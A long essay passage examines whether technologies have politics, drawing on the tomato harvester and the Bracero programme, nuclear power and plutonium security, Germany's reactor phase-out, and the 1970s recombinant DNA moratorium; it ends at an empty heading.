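Winner did not think anyone had planned this. He cites William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy and cleared the developers of any wish to concentrate the industry. He blames a process in which "the technological deck has been stacked in advance". For decades, he argues, research at America's land-grant colleges, which have a public duty to serve agriculture, had tended to favour large agricultural businesses. Scientific knowledge, invention and profit reinforced one another, so a breeder and an engineer who only wanted to solve a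 hard problem produced something that large farms could use and small ones could not. He concludes that the harvester was "an embodiment" of a social order that rewarded some people and punished others, not just a symbol of it. His argument does not depend on intention, though Zielinski (2024), in *Do Tomatoes (Still) Have Politics?*, argues that there was more of it than Winner allowed.

Winner places the harvester among the flexible technologies. His evidence is the electronic sorter, a later addition that changed the machine's effect on the balance of wealth and power. Yet he also writes that the machines are compatible "only" with highly concentrated tomato growing, which is close to saying they require it. That seems too strong, because small growers could in principle have shared a harvester, although a crop that ripens all at once would have made it hard to take turns.

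### Whose jobs, and which farms

The agricultural economist Philip Martin disputed much of this. He worked at Davis, for the university that the farm workers were suing, but his figures should still be considered. Martin (1985), in *Western Farm Labor Issues*, put the tomato harvest workforce at 44,000 in 1963 and about 8,000 in 1983, a drop fairly close to Winner's estimate of the jobs lost. But more than 85 percent of the 1963 workers were braceros, Mexican men whom the United States admitted for seasonal farm work. At most, about 6,600 workers were not braceros. Martin suggested that the machine had arguably created jobs for Americans, mostly Mexican-American women and their children, who sorted tomatoes on it.

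This way of counting understates the losses because it leaves out those of the braceros. But it does show that most of the people who lost work in the tomato harvest held jobs that depended on a government programme, and the government ended it in 1964.

Martin also denied that the machine had started the decline in the number of tomato farms. By his count, the number fell 63 percent between 1945 and 1964, while the average acreage per farm tripled, and 36 percent between 1959 and 1978. The 36 percent figure is hard to reconcile with Winner's drop from 4,000 growers to 600, and the two men may not have been counting the same farms. If Martin is right, large growers were taking over before the harvester arrived. That weakens the claim that the machine reshaped the industry, but is consistent with the claim that the machine embodied an existing order.

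### The end of the Bracero programme

The Bracero programme ran from 1942 to 1964 and at its height supplied almost half a million seasonal workers a year. In March 1962 the Kennedy administration raised the wage farmers had to pay braceros, which made them much less attractive to hire. The Johnson administration closed the programme on 31 December 1964, mainly to improve wages and employment for American farm workers.

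Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, which appeared in the *American Economic Review*, tested whether the closure had that effect. They searched government archives for the number of braceros in each state, and measured how exposed a state was by the Mexican share of its hired seasonal farm workers in 1955. Then they compared wages before and after the programme ended. In simplified form, their equation is:

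log wage = state effect + time effect + γ × (Mexican share in 1955) × (1 from 1965 onwards, 0 before)

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, such as Texas and Vermont. The time effect removes anything that happened to every state in the same quarter. The remaining term, γ, shows whether wages rose more in the states that lost more workers.

In their 2017 draft, Clemens and colleagues worked out what γ should be under different assumptions. If farmers could not change how they farmed, γ would be about 0.4, and wages would rise by about 12 percent in a state where braceros had been 30 percent of the workforce. If farmers could only buy more of the equipment they already used, γ would be about 0.1, and wages in that state would rise by about 3 percent. If they could switch to a labour-saving technology or to other crops, γ would be about zero. The economists' estimate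 of γ for hourly wages was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.07, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They could reject both 0.1 and 0.4. They also found no significant rise in the employment of American seasonal workers.

The economists think technology is a large part of the explanation. Harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output had been available since the late 1950s, but Californian growers bought them in large numbers only as the braceros left. In Ohio, which had almost no braceros, there was no such jump. They found similar but weaker signs in cotton harvesting and in preparing fields for sugar beets. For asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers and citrus, no comparable machine existed. In five of those six crops, production fell in the states that had relied on braceros, relative to other states, and stayed down.

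Congressional votes count against the possibility that the programme ended because growers expected machines to replace the braceros and stopped defending it. Support collapsed in 1963 only among representatives of states that did not use the programme, while representatives of the states that relied on it backed it to the end. The study's wage result, which rests on 46 states, is firmer than its tomato comparison, which covers only two. The economists call their evidence on technology suggestive.

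So a change in labour law made the harvester profitable, at least at that time. Hanna and Lorenzen had started work on it 15 years earlier, when braceros were plentiful, so the law did not cause its invention. Without their work, tomato growers would have been in the same position as lettuce growers and would probably have planted less. According to one account cited by FERN, a food-reporting organisation, the harvester kept production in California that would otherwise have moved to Mexico. Growers mechanised so suddenly because the law changed, and the harvester's size and price help explain which of them were still growing tomatoes afterwards. Blocking the machine in 1964 would not have brought back the braceros' jobs, though it might have saved some of the smaller farms.

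### Suing over the research budget

The harvester had already dominated the tomato fields for a decade when opponents went to court, and their suit was aimed at the machines that would come next. In 1979 California Rural Legal Assistance, a federally subsidised antipoverty group, sued the University of California on behalf of a group of farm workers and the California Agrarian Action Project, which campaigned for small farmers and the rural poor. TIME's *Rural Luddites* reported that the antipoverty group wanted a court to stop the university from using state money to develop farm machines, and that it expected new tomato, grape and lettuce pickers to put 120,000 people out of work. According to Martin, the plaintiffs also objected to research on herbicides and new crop varieties that saved labour. They wanted a moratorium on all of this research until an outside review could check that it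 served the purposes Congress had set, including "a sound and prosperous agriculture and rural life".

The university answered that the plaintiffs' argument would rule out any research with a practical use. It also raised academic freedom.

For a while the plaintiffs had an ally in Bob Bergland, President Carter's agriculture secretary, who told reporters in Fresno that he would not put federal money into any project that saved farm labour. The Christian Science Monitor's *US farm aid to be steered clear of mechanization trend* noted that he stood by this in a speech to his own department. Within a week of that speech, a judge ruled that the university must stand trial (The New York Times, 1980).

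Rulings in 1985 narrowed the case by removing the plaintiffs' factual charges from the trial, such as the charge that mechanisation research displaced workers and eliminated small farms. The plaintiffs also lost or dropped their claim that some of the university's regents held interests in companies that profited from the research. This left a claim under the Hatch Act of 1887, which gives federal money to state agricultural research stations. Judge Raymond Marsh upheld that claim in November 1987. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UC Ordered to Alter Focus of Farm Research*, he held that federally funded projects must give "primary consideration" to the small family farmer, and gave the university 90 days to produce a plan. He ordered the university to set up a process for weighing the interests of the people whom Congress meant the research to help, but did not ban any machine.

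The university won on appeal on 25 May 1989, so it never had to comply for long. In *California Agrarian Action Project, Inc. v. Regents of the University of California*, three judges of the California Court of Appeal pointed out that the phrase "small family farmer" appears neither in the Hatch Act nor in its legislative history. The Department of Agriculture, which administers the Act, had approved the university's existing review procedures, and the judges deferred to its interpretation of the Act. They added that "the judiciary is not the forum to debate national farm policy" and that the trial court had never found that federally funded research had harmed small farmers or anyone else. After ten years of litigation, no court had decided whether the harvester caused the harm alleged in the suit.

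In a 1977 law, Congress declared that no federal farm programme should put family farms at an unfair economic disadvantage, and it required the agriculture secretary to report every year on how new technologies might affect them. This is close to the examination that Winner wanted before a society adopts a technology, but the law did not require anyone to act on the reports.

### Research money as a point of control

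Research funding is an attractive place to set limits early. The public pays for the research, so it has some claim to decide what to fund, and refusing a grant does not require anyone to give up a machine they already own. A small amount of funding can also affect many projects. Federal money made up about 3 percent of the research station's budget, but the Los Angeles Times reported that it supported 528 of the university's 1,327 projects.

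A review panel in 1949 could hardly have predicted the loss of thousands of farms, because the project was then just two men with little money and an idea that their colleagues found funny. The best time for a decision was probably between 1959, when the machine first worked, and 1963, when it still picked only 1 percent of the crop. By then its cost and likely customers were fairly clear, but private manufacturers were also involved, and withholding university grants would not have stopped them from selling harvesters.

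The campaign may have achieved more outside court. According to a UC Davis account, the bad publicity forced the university to create a Small Farm Center in 1979, and the activists later helped write a state bill that funded research on sustainable agriculture. Martin told the radio station CapRadio that young engineers and plant scientists learned that labour-saving work would not help their careers. If so, the suit limited research even though the plaintiffs lost. In 1985, however, Martin had said that mechanisation slowed because farmers had plenty of workers and little reason to replace them. Both explanations could be true, but it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

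The limit on research did not last. The radio station News Talk KIT reported that the Department of Agriculture had put nearly $300 million over a decade into automating fruit, vegetable and similar crops. Farmers were now complaining that they could not find enough people to pick these crops.

### Paying the losers instead

Many economists would say that the plaintiffs had the wrong target, because a society can keep a machine that makes tomatoes cheaper, tax some of the gain and compensate the people who lost by it. In *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, Schmitz and Seckler (1970) estimated the gross social return on the money spent developing the harvester at around 1,000 percent, and found that the net return would still have been highly favourable after compensating displaced workers for their lost wages. The Bracero study strengthens this objection by suggesting that keeping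 labour scarce and machines out would have led growers to plant less without raising pickers' wages much.

But nobody compensated the pickers because, according to Schmitz and Seckler, they had no organisation to demand it. Winner's claim about embodiment matters here, since the workers' weakness made it easy for researchers to overlook them and for those who benefited to keep the gains afterwards. Most of the pickers were Mexican citizens with no vote in the United States. A remedy that depends on the losers having political power will not reach people like them unless somebody else takes up their cause. Compensation for lost wages also does nothing for a small grower who wants to keep farming, or for anyone who wants a say in what the university works on next.

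None of this shows that refusing the machine would have been better. Even the United Farm Workers did not ask for that. In The Nation's *The Farm Workers’ Next Battle*, the union recounted telling the regents that it did not oppose mechanisation and that the university had done "a very good half of the job". A limit and compensation could have worked together. If the state had withheld money for labour-saving machines until someone compensated the workers displaced by the last one, growers who wanted the next machine would have had a reason to pay.

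## Nuclear power and the institutions it requires

Engineers could have built the parkway bridges higher or the tomato harvester smaller, but Winner did not believe they could redesign nuclear power in the same way. He granted that they might manage some of its health risks, but thought people were "dead wrong" to expect a better reactor to remove its social effects. This makes nuclear power the main test of his claim that some technologies are inherently political.

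### Engels on mills, railways and ships

The claim that some technologies require authority is older than nuclear power. Friedrich Engels made it in his 1872 essay *On Authority*, a reply to anarchists who wanted to abolish authority altogether. He asked them to imagine that the revolution had already happened and workers owned the factories in common. In a cotton mill, the fibre would still pass through at least six operations, mostly in different rooms, and the machines would still depend on steam. Everyone would have to work fixed hours, and someone would have to settle daily questions about materials and methods. Railway workers would have to keep to exact times to prevent accidents. On a ship in danger, everyone's life would depend on instant obedience to one person. Engels concluded that abolishing authority in large-scale industry would mean abolishing the industry itself and going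 back to the spinning wheel.

The argument proves less than it seems to, because Engels defines authority as the imposition of another person's will on ours. By that definition a majority vote is authoritarian, since the people who lose it have to comply, and Engels accepts this. In his mill, the workers first agree on their hours, and then a delegate or, if possible, a majority vote settles the rest. He says a committee could run the railway. So the mill requires only common rules that bind everyone, and a cooperative could vote on those. In Winner's summary, the workers submit to "the persons in charge of factory operations", which makes the mill more hierarchical than it is in Engels. Winner also notes that Marx expected machinery to make the hierarchical division of labour obsolete, so Marx and Engels, though close collaborators, disagreed about what the same machines required.

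Only the ship needs a single commander, and only in an emergency. Winner himself observes that a docked ship needs just a caretaker. To show that a technology requires a strict hierarchy, one has to show that a delay or disagreement in running it could be fatal at any time, as on a ship in a storm.

### The bomb's chain of command

The atomic bomb, Winner's clearest example, comes close to requiring a particular kind of institution. Nobody has seriously proposed letting the crew of a missile submarine vote on whether to launch. Winner wrote that the chain of command must be "closed to all influences that might make its workings unpredictable".

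Nuclear weapons require a chain of command, but governments still choose how much power to put at the top of it, and nuclear states have chosen differently. President Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. American engineers later fitted many weapons with locks that open only with a code from higher command, while Britain has relied more on the discipline of its submarine crews.

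Winner worried that the habits of the people who manage the bomb would spread to the rest of political life. Elaine Scarry, in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), argued that something like this had already happened, because the American president's power to launch missiles alone has taken the decision to go to war away from Congress and the public. This is a serious loss, but having nuclear weapons does not require all of it. For example, Congress could require a second person's consent to a first strike without stopping the missiles from working.

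### Ayres on plutonium

An ordinary power station needs strict command much less than a ship in a storm does. Winner's argument that civilian nuclear power threatens liberty depends mostly on plutonium. He took the argument from Russell Ayres's *Policing Plutonium*, published in a Harvard law review in 1975.

Uranium-fuelled reactors make some plutonium as they run. When Ayres was writing, American companies left it in the spent fuel, mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief would have needed massive lead containers to handle it. The industry wanted to separate the plutonium, ship it to factories and make it into new fuel. Separated plutonium is much easier to steal. It is deadly if inhaled, but a few people could carry it in airtight containers and work on it without heavy shielding. Ayres believed that a private group could use it to build a crude bomb with a force of up to a thousand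 tons of TNT, or scatter it.

He then asked what a government would have to do to prevent this. It could not rely on bookkeeping, because the Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated the industry, allowed an error of 0.5 percent in the accounts for plutonium. A factory that handled 2,000 kilograms between stock checks could lose ten kilograms without exceeding the permitted error, and the International Atomic Energy Agency counts eight as enough for a bomb. The government would therefore have to watch the workers. In 1974 Congress had already let the commission require investigations of their "character, associations, and loyalty". At the Kerr-McGee nuclear fuel plant in Oklahoma, managers gave workers lie detector tests that included questions about union membership, talking to reporters, "anti-nuclear activities" and affairs with colleagues. Workers who refused the test lost their positions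 and went to menial jobs.

The government would also have to watch people outside the industry. Consultants had advised the commission to plan for an attack by fifteen trained men, up to three of them insiders. They had also called infiltration of suspect groups the most important kind of intelligence. Ayres doubted that judges would restrain the police much. Judges had granted all 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971 and had refused only five of 860 in 1972.

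If somebody stole plutonium, Ayres expected the authorities to go much further. Well-wrapped plutonium is about as hard to detect from a distance as gold or heroin, so police would have to search inside buildings, perhaps across a whole city. He thought the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming, and he discussed martial law as a possible next step. He urged Congress to weigh all this before it allowed plutonium recycling, because afterwards the danger would be real and judges and legislators would find it hard to refuse police requests.

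Ayres and Winner argue that when a city could be lost, officials will think almost any measure that slightly reduces the risk is worthwhile. Neither claims that plutonium makes a police state strictly necessary, and Winner concedes that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense. But the officials' reasoning has no obvious stopping point. That is a good reason to fear it, though it also makes the argument hard to confine to plutonium, since officials can reason the same way about germs or hijacked airliners.

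Ayres also mentions alternatives that would burden citizens less. Companies could "spike" plutonium with highly radioactive material so that thieves could not handle it, or surround it with more concrete and armour. If these measures had worked well enough, engineers could have done part of the job he expected informers to do. So even on his own account, plutonium fuel was not completely inflexible.

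### What happened to civilian plutonium

The United States did not carry out the plan. President Ford announced in October 1976 that reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel, should not go ahead as planned, and President Carter deferred it indefinitely in April 1977. Both mainly feared that other countries would use the same kind of plant to make weapons. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a research reactor supplied by Canada. Civil liberties had become an official topic by then, and Congress's Office of Technology Assessment discussed them in a 1977 chapter, *The Non-State Adversary*, but they were not the reason for the decision. This fits Winner's complaint that arguments about freedom rarely determine the outcome in such matters, though the country avoided the threat to freedom anyway.

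President Reagan reversed Carter's policy in 1981, but companies did not return to reprocessing, because uranium was cheap and separating plutonium was expensive. Winner had assumed in his 1980 essay that uranium would run out.

France, Britain and Japan went ahead with separating plutonium from spent fuel. French reactors have used recycled plutonium since 1987, and trucks carry it from the reprocessing plant at La Hague, on the Channel coast, to a fuel factory in the south. Britain separated well over 100 tonnes of plutonium before it stopped reprocessing in 2022. Japan opened a small plant at Tokai in 1977 and in 1993 began building a much larger one at Rokkasho, whose completion its owner has postponed more than two dozen times.

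These countries still hold free elections, and their courts still rule against their governments. But Ayres was right about some things. In 1976 the British parliament gave the constables who guard nuclear sites and shipments wider powers to carry guns. In 2003, after Greenpeace activists stopped a plutonium truck in Chalon-sur-Saône, the French government classified information about such shipments as a defence secret. In West Germany, the domestic intelligence service broke into the home of Klaus Traube, a manager at the company building a plutonium-fuelled reactor at Kalkar, and planted a microphone because it wrongly suspected him of helping terrorists. The magazine *Der Spiegel* exposed the operation in 1977, and the scandal badly damaged the interior minister.

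The Traube case is almost exactly what Ayres predicted two years earlier. It also shows that a free press and an embarrassed parliament could still resist, which he had thought would be difficult once the danger was real.

Ayres's worst predictions remain untested. As far as the public knows, no thief has ever taken a bomb's worth of plutonium from a civilian plant, so no government has had to decide whether to search a whole city for it. But governments have done similar things for other reasons. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States wiretapped people without warrants, although it had no commercial plutonium recycling. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the French government declared a state of emergency, unrelated to the country's plutonium, under which police searched several thousand homes and other premises without a judge's approval. Fear of terrorism alone seems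 to be enough to produce the powers that Ayres warned about.

American nuclear plants remained under strict security even after the country gave up recycling plutonium. Diamond (1981), a newspaper energy reporter writing in a law review, listed the physical barriers, surveillance, alarms and, when necessary, deadly force that protected nuclear facilities and materials.

The American limit may now be ending. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to offer companies surplus plutonium from the weapons programme as fuel for new kinds of reactors, and to reconsider reprocessing. In October the department invited companies to apply for the plutonium. Critics in Congress objected, as Ford and Carter had, mainly because of the risk that nuclear weapons would spread. If the programme goes ahead, private companies will have to ship and store separated plutonium in the United States,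 and Ayres's questions about their workers will arise again.

### Rival reactors in France

The historian Gabrielle Hecht found that reactors of the same basic type could come with different politics, which is evidence that nuclear power does not require one political order. *The Radiance of France* (1998) compares two French programmes of the 1950s that both used gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores. At Marcoule, on the Rhône, engineers of the state's atomic energy commission gave priority to plutonium for weapons, before any French government had openly decided to build a bomb. Fuel meant for weapons has to come out of the reactor early, so they designed a reactor called G2 in which workers could change the fuel while it was running. At Chinon, on the Loire, engineers of the nationalised electricity company, EDF, gave priority to electricity and tried to make it cheap.

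The two organisations also wanted different relations between the state and industry. The commission gave large parts of its projects to private companies. EDF divided the work into smaller contracts and kept overall control, which suited the many people on its staff who believed in public ownership. Hecht calls this "technopolitics", the practice of designing or using technology to pursue political goals. In 1969 the government abandoned the French design for an American one that used ordinary water, despite protests from unions and engineers who regarded the French reactor as a national achievement.

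Hecht's work is strong evidence against the idea that a reactor determines the politics of the society around it. French engineers could design reactors for war or for household electricity, and to support private industry or public ownership. Her work is weaker evidence about how the industry itself is organised, because the two French organisations she studied were both large, staffed by experts and fairly closed to outsiders, and neither gave the people of Marcoule or Chinon a vote on reactor design.

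In Winner's grid, nuclear power belongs mainly with the technologies that require a particular arrangement inside the technical system. A plant needs trained operators who follow procedures, guards, and an authority that can shut it down, and no country has run one without them. In the surrounding society, nuclear power is strongly compatible with a powerful central state and large companies, but democracies, dictatorships, public utilities and private firms have all run reactors for decades. The claim that plutonium would force a state to watch its ordinary citizens has not held up, though it remains a reasonable warning about what a frightened government might do after a theft.

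### Germany's phase-out

Germany reversed the choice that Winner considered decisive, the adoption of nuclear power. It built its first nuclear stations in the 1960s and later spent more than twenty years phasing them out.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) traces the phase-out back to protests in the 1970s and to the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, which spread radioactive fallout over much of the country. In 1998 the Social Democrats and the Greens formed a government under Gerhard Schröder. It banned new reactors and negotiated a plan with the industry to close the existing ones by about 2022. The plan became law in 2002. A centre-right government under Angela Merkel took office in 2009 and extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. An estimated 250,000 Germans protested in the days and weeks after the Fukushima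 accident in Japan on 11 March 2011. Merkel suspended the extensions almost at once and took eight older reactors offline, and by May her government had returned to the 2022 deadline.

In the summer of 2011 the German parliament wrote a closing date for each reactor into law. The eight that were already offline never restarted, and the other nine closed between 2015 and 2023. The last three were due to close at the end of 2022, but after Russia invaded Ukraine and cut its gas deliveries that year, the government let them run through the winter, until 15 April 2023. The Constitutional Court upheld the phase-out in 2016 but found that some of the companies were owed compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

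### Measuring the cost of a limit

That payment was a small part of the cost. When a country closes working reactors, other power stations have to replace their electricity. Jarvis and colleagues wanted to know which ones did so, how much it cost, and how many people died as a result. This is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a German coal plant would have done on a given day if the reactors had stayed open.

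They used a machine learning program to estimate it. They gave the program data on how much electricity Germans used each hour, the weather, the price of fuel, the output of wind and solar power, and the characteristics of individual power stations. The program learned how much each station usually generated under given conditions. The economists then had it predict every station's output for each hour twice, once with the closures and once without them:

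extra output = predicted output with the closures − predicted output without them

For instance, if a coal plant would have produced 300 megawatt-hours in some hour with the reactors open and 400 with them closed, they attributed the extra 100 to the phase-out. They then calculated the fuel costs, carbon emissions and local air pollution from the extra output. They also estimated how many more people would die from breathing the pollution and put a monetary value on those deaths.

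The economists found that coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The 2020 working paper put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, over 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* took its death count from a version the economists had circulated shortly before. It gave the cost of the pollution as $8.7 billion, or roughly $8 million per death. Valuing each death at half as much would make the total cost much lower without changing the number of deaths.

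Jarvis and colleagues lowered their $12 billion estimate before publication, though some people still repeat it. In the journal version (2022), which uses data up to 2019, they estimated a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. They still attributed most of it to air pollution and concluded that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile.

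Other researchers have reached quite different numbers. In the preprint *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, Pineda, Núñez-Mujica and colleagues (2025) estimated 5,800 avoidable deaths and 230 million tons of greenhouse gases since 2011. That is just under 500 deaths a year over about twelve years, less than half the earlier figure. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by WePlanet, which campaigns for nuclear power, put the total at 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by March 2026. Its emissions figure is about four times as high as that of Pineda and colleagues, probably because the two groups made very different assumptions about how much coal the reactors would have displaced.

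The phase-out's effect on emissions may also have been temporary. *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?* (Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi, 2025) compares Germany with a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of other countries that stands in for a Germany without the phase-out. Emissions from fossil fuels fell in both, but more slowly in the real Germany. The gap then narrowed as Germans built more wind and solar power, and by 2023 it had disappeared. This is encouraging, but it does not cancel the extra emissions of earlier years. It also does not show that the reactors would have been useless in 2023, because a Germany that had kept them and built the same wind and solar power would have burned less coal than either the real Germany or the synthetic one.

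Defenders of the phase-out point to the cost of waste. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Green party, says in *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power* that Germany will have to spend around €170 billion on disposing of radioactive waste by 2100. This cost is a strong argument against building reactors, but a much weaker one for closing them early, because Germany already had most of that waste in 2011 and has to store it in any case.

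There is a larger dispute over what Germany should have built. Jan Emblemsvåg's *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (2024) estimated that the country spent €696 billion, including subsidies, on its energy transition between 2002 and 2022, and argued that investing in nuclear power would have cut emissions much further for about half the money. Fraunhofer ISI's *Critical response to the scientific article* called his method fundamentally flawed because he compared the cash flows of selected technologies and left out the other costs of an energy system. It also suggested that he had overestimated investment in wind power in 2002 by a factor of about four. The €696 billion is not the cost of the nuclear phase-out, since most of it went on building renewable energy.

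The estimates by Jarvis and colleagues seem the best available for the question they address, at least for the 2010s. For some 83 million people, €3 billion to €8 billion a year is about €35 to €95 each. Plenty of Germans might pay that to live without reactors. But most of that sum represents deaths from air pollution rather than a bill that everyone shares, and nobody can say which of the people who died would otherwise have lived. *Out of phase* (Deschenes 2022) suggests that this is partly why 81 percent of Germans supported the policy in a 2015 survey. People can easily picture a nuclear accident, but doctors can't trace a particular death to a particular coal plant.

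Much of this harm came from Germany closing its reactors before its coal plants. The country plans to stop burning coal by 2038 at the latest, so closing the coal plants first could have led to the same energy mix with far fewer deaths during the transition.

### Diablo Canyon

The reactor in the title of Winner's book is Diablo Canyon, on the California coast near San Luis Obispo, where he grew up. The last chapter describes his bus tour of the unfinished plant. As he looked down at its two white domes, a grey whale surfaced offshore, and he realised that the questions he had been studying elsewhere now applied to his home town.

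He calls Diablo Canyon a prime example of an inherently political technology, because it needs authoritarian management and extremely tight security. He also lists more ordinary complaints. The Pacific Gas and Electric Company had chosen the site partly because studies found it free of earthquake danger, and even some environmental organisations had approved it for that reason. Geologists later found an active fault just offshore. The cost rose to $5.5 billion, ten times the original estimate. Police arrested several thousand protesters at the gates in the early 1980s.

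Winner's deepest objection was that the plant did not belong where it was built. He called it "a hideous mistake" in that landscape, whatever a cost-benefit study might show. Building it elsewhere would have met this objection. He suggested that the community take over the unopened plant and make it a public park, a monument to the nuclear age where parents could take their children for picnics. Nobody took up the proposal, because the company had already spent too much money and too many people had built careers on the project. Both reactors were in commercial service by 1986.

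California had meanwhile limited nuclear power in a different way. In 1976 it stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had a proven way to dispose of the waste. The industry sued, and in 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld the law because the state had justified it by cost, the kind of argument Winner distrusted. California had argued that unsolved waste problems could make reactors unreliable and expensive. Only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety, so the same moratorium might have failed if the state had cited fear of radiation instead.

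The plan to close Diablo Canyon did much worse. In 2016 its owner agreed with environmental groups and labour unions to shut both reactors when their licences expired, in 2024 and 2025, and state regulators approved the closure in 2018. The reactors supplied nearly a tenth of California's electricity. In August 2020 a heat wave caused rolling blackouts, and state officials began to doubt that they could replace the plant in time. In September 2022 the legislature voted to let it run until 2029 and 2030 and offered the company a loan of up to $1.4 billion. The company then asked the federal government to renew the reactors' licences for twenty years. The reactors are still running, but state law requires them to close in 2029 and 2030 unless the legislature postpones the closure again.

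### How long the limits lasted

Other governments have reversed or paused plans to phase out nuclear power. Swedes voted for a phase-out in a 1980 referendum, and their parliament set a deadline of 2010. Only two of the country's twelve reactors had closed by then, and parliament voted that year to allow replacements. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in 2025. South Korea put its phase-out on hold, according to Deschenes, because of worries about energy security.

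In most of these cases, a government promised that a later government would close reactors that were still working. When the date arrived, the plants were earning money and supplying electricity, so lock-in favoured keeping them open, and a war or a heat wave gave politicians a reason to delay. A distant deadline gives opponents of a phase-out many years to win the single reversal they need.

Once a country has closed its reactors, lock-in starts to favour the limit. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and their last reactors closed in 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, voters rejected it by a huge majority in 2011, three months after Fukushima. The Italian government has more recently begun planning new reactors, but it has to start almost from nothing.

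Germany is now in a similar position. Public support for the nuclear phase-out had faded by the time it was completed in April 2023, when a poll for the broadcaster ARD found that most Germans thought closing the last reactors was wrong. WePlanet (2025) mentions reports on restarting recently closed reactors by the early 2030s. But the operators have been dismantling the plants. In October 2025 they blew up the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen, in Bavaria, where the last reactor had shut down less than four years before.

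## The recombinant DNA moratorium

Molecular biologists called for a limit on gene splicing in 1974, two years after the first published report of the technique, when few laboratories could use it and no industry depended on it. Governments, by contrast, tried to limit nuclear power after companies had built reactors. In a typical gene-splicing experiment, scientists use an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, and insert a piece of DNA from another organism, such as a frog or a human. They then put the plasmid into a living bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA every time it divides.

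### The letter and the conference

The moratorium began with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford who was working with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some rodents. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, another biologist, Robert Pollack, worried that the tumour genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in laboratories that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments.

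Others went ahead. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a gene that made it resistant to an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the dangers, and the academy turned to Berg. The result was an open letter by eleven scientists, including Cohen and Boyer. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked biologists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment:

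1. giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
2. linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds most American biomedical research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never take place.

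About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, with several lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume behind barriers that matched its estimated danger. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended strict standards at first and looser ones if the risks proved smaller than feared. It still ruled out a few experiments, such as splicing genes for toxins.

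The most useful idea to come out of Asilomar was biological containment. Even a careful technician can spill something, so biologists would breed bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

As far as anyone knows, every laboratory respected the halt between the letter and the conference. It was easy to respect because it covered only two types of experiment and everyone expected a meeting to reconsider it within months. The people asking for it were leaders of the field who were giving up experiments of their own, and no company yet depended on the technique. But Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, recalled that by the spring of 1976, a year after Asilomar, the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he gives this as one reason he issued official rules before NIH had finished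 studying their environmental impact.

### The guidelines and their sanction

NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and assigned each of the others a level of physical containment. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes these levels roughly as follows.

| Level | Main precautions |
|---|---|
| P1 | The ordinary practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory |
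| P2 | Safety cabinets for certain operations |
| P3 | Air flows inward through the whole laboratory, so that germs do not drift out |
| P4 | Scientists work through glove ports in airtight cabinets, behind further barriers |

A second scale, from EK1 to EK3, graded the bacteria. EK1 meant a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which rarely settles in the human gut. For EK2, biologists had to weaken the strain until only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and for EK3 they had to confirm this by feeding it to animals. The guidelines specified both the type of laboratory and the strain, so scientists could not freely substitute stricter precautions in one for weaker precautions in the other.

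At first the rules bound only researchers funded by the NIH. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies chose to comply, but nobody could punish a company that refused. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on the subject in 1977, some of which would have extended the rules to industry. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none reached a vote of the full House or Senate.

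University scientists who broke the rules could lose their federal grants. In 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into the bone marrow cells of two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his division. In 1977, biologists in San Francisco racing to copy the rat insulin gene used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one. A threat to funding works well when nearly everyone in a field depends on the same funder, as American biologists still did in the 1970s.

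### How the rules loosened

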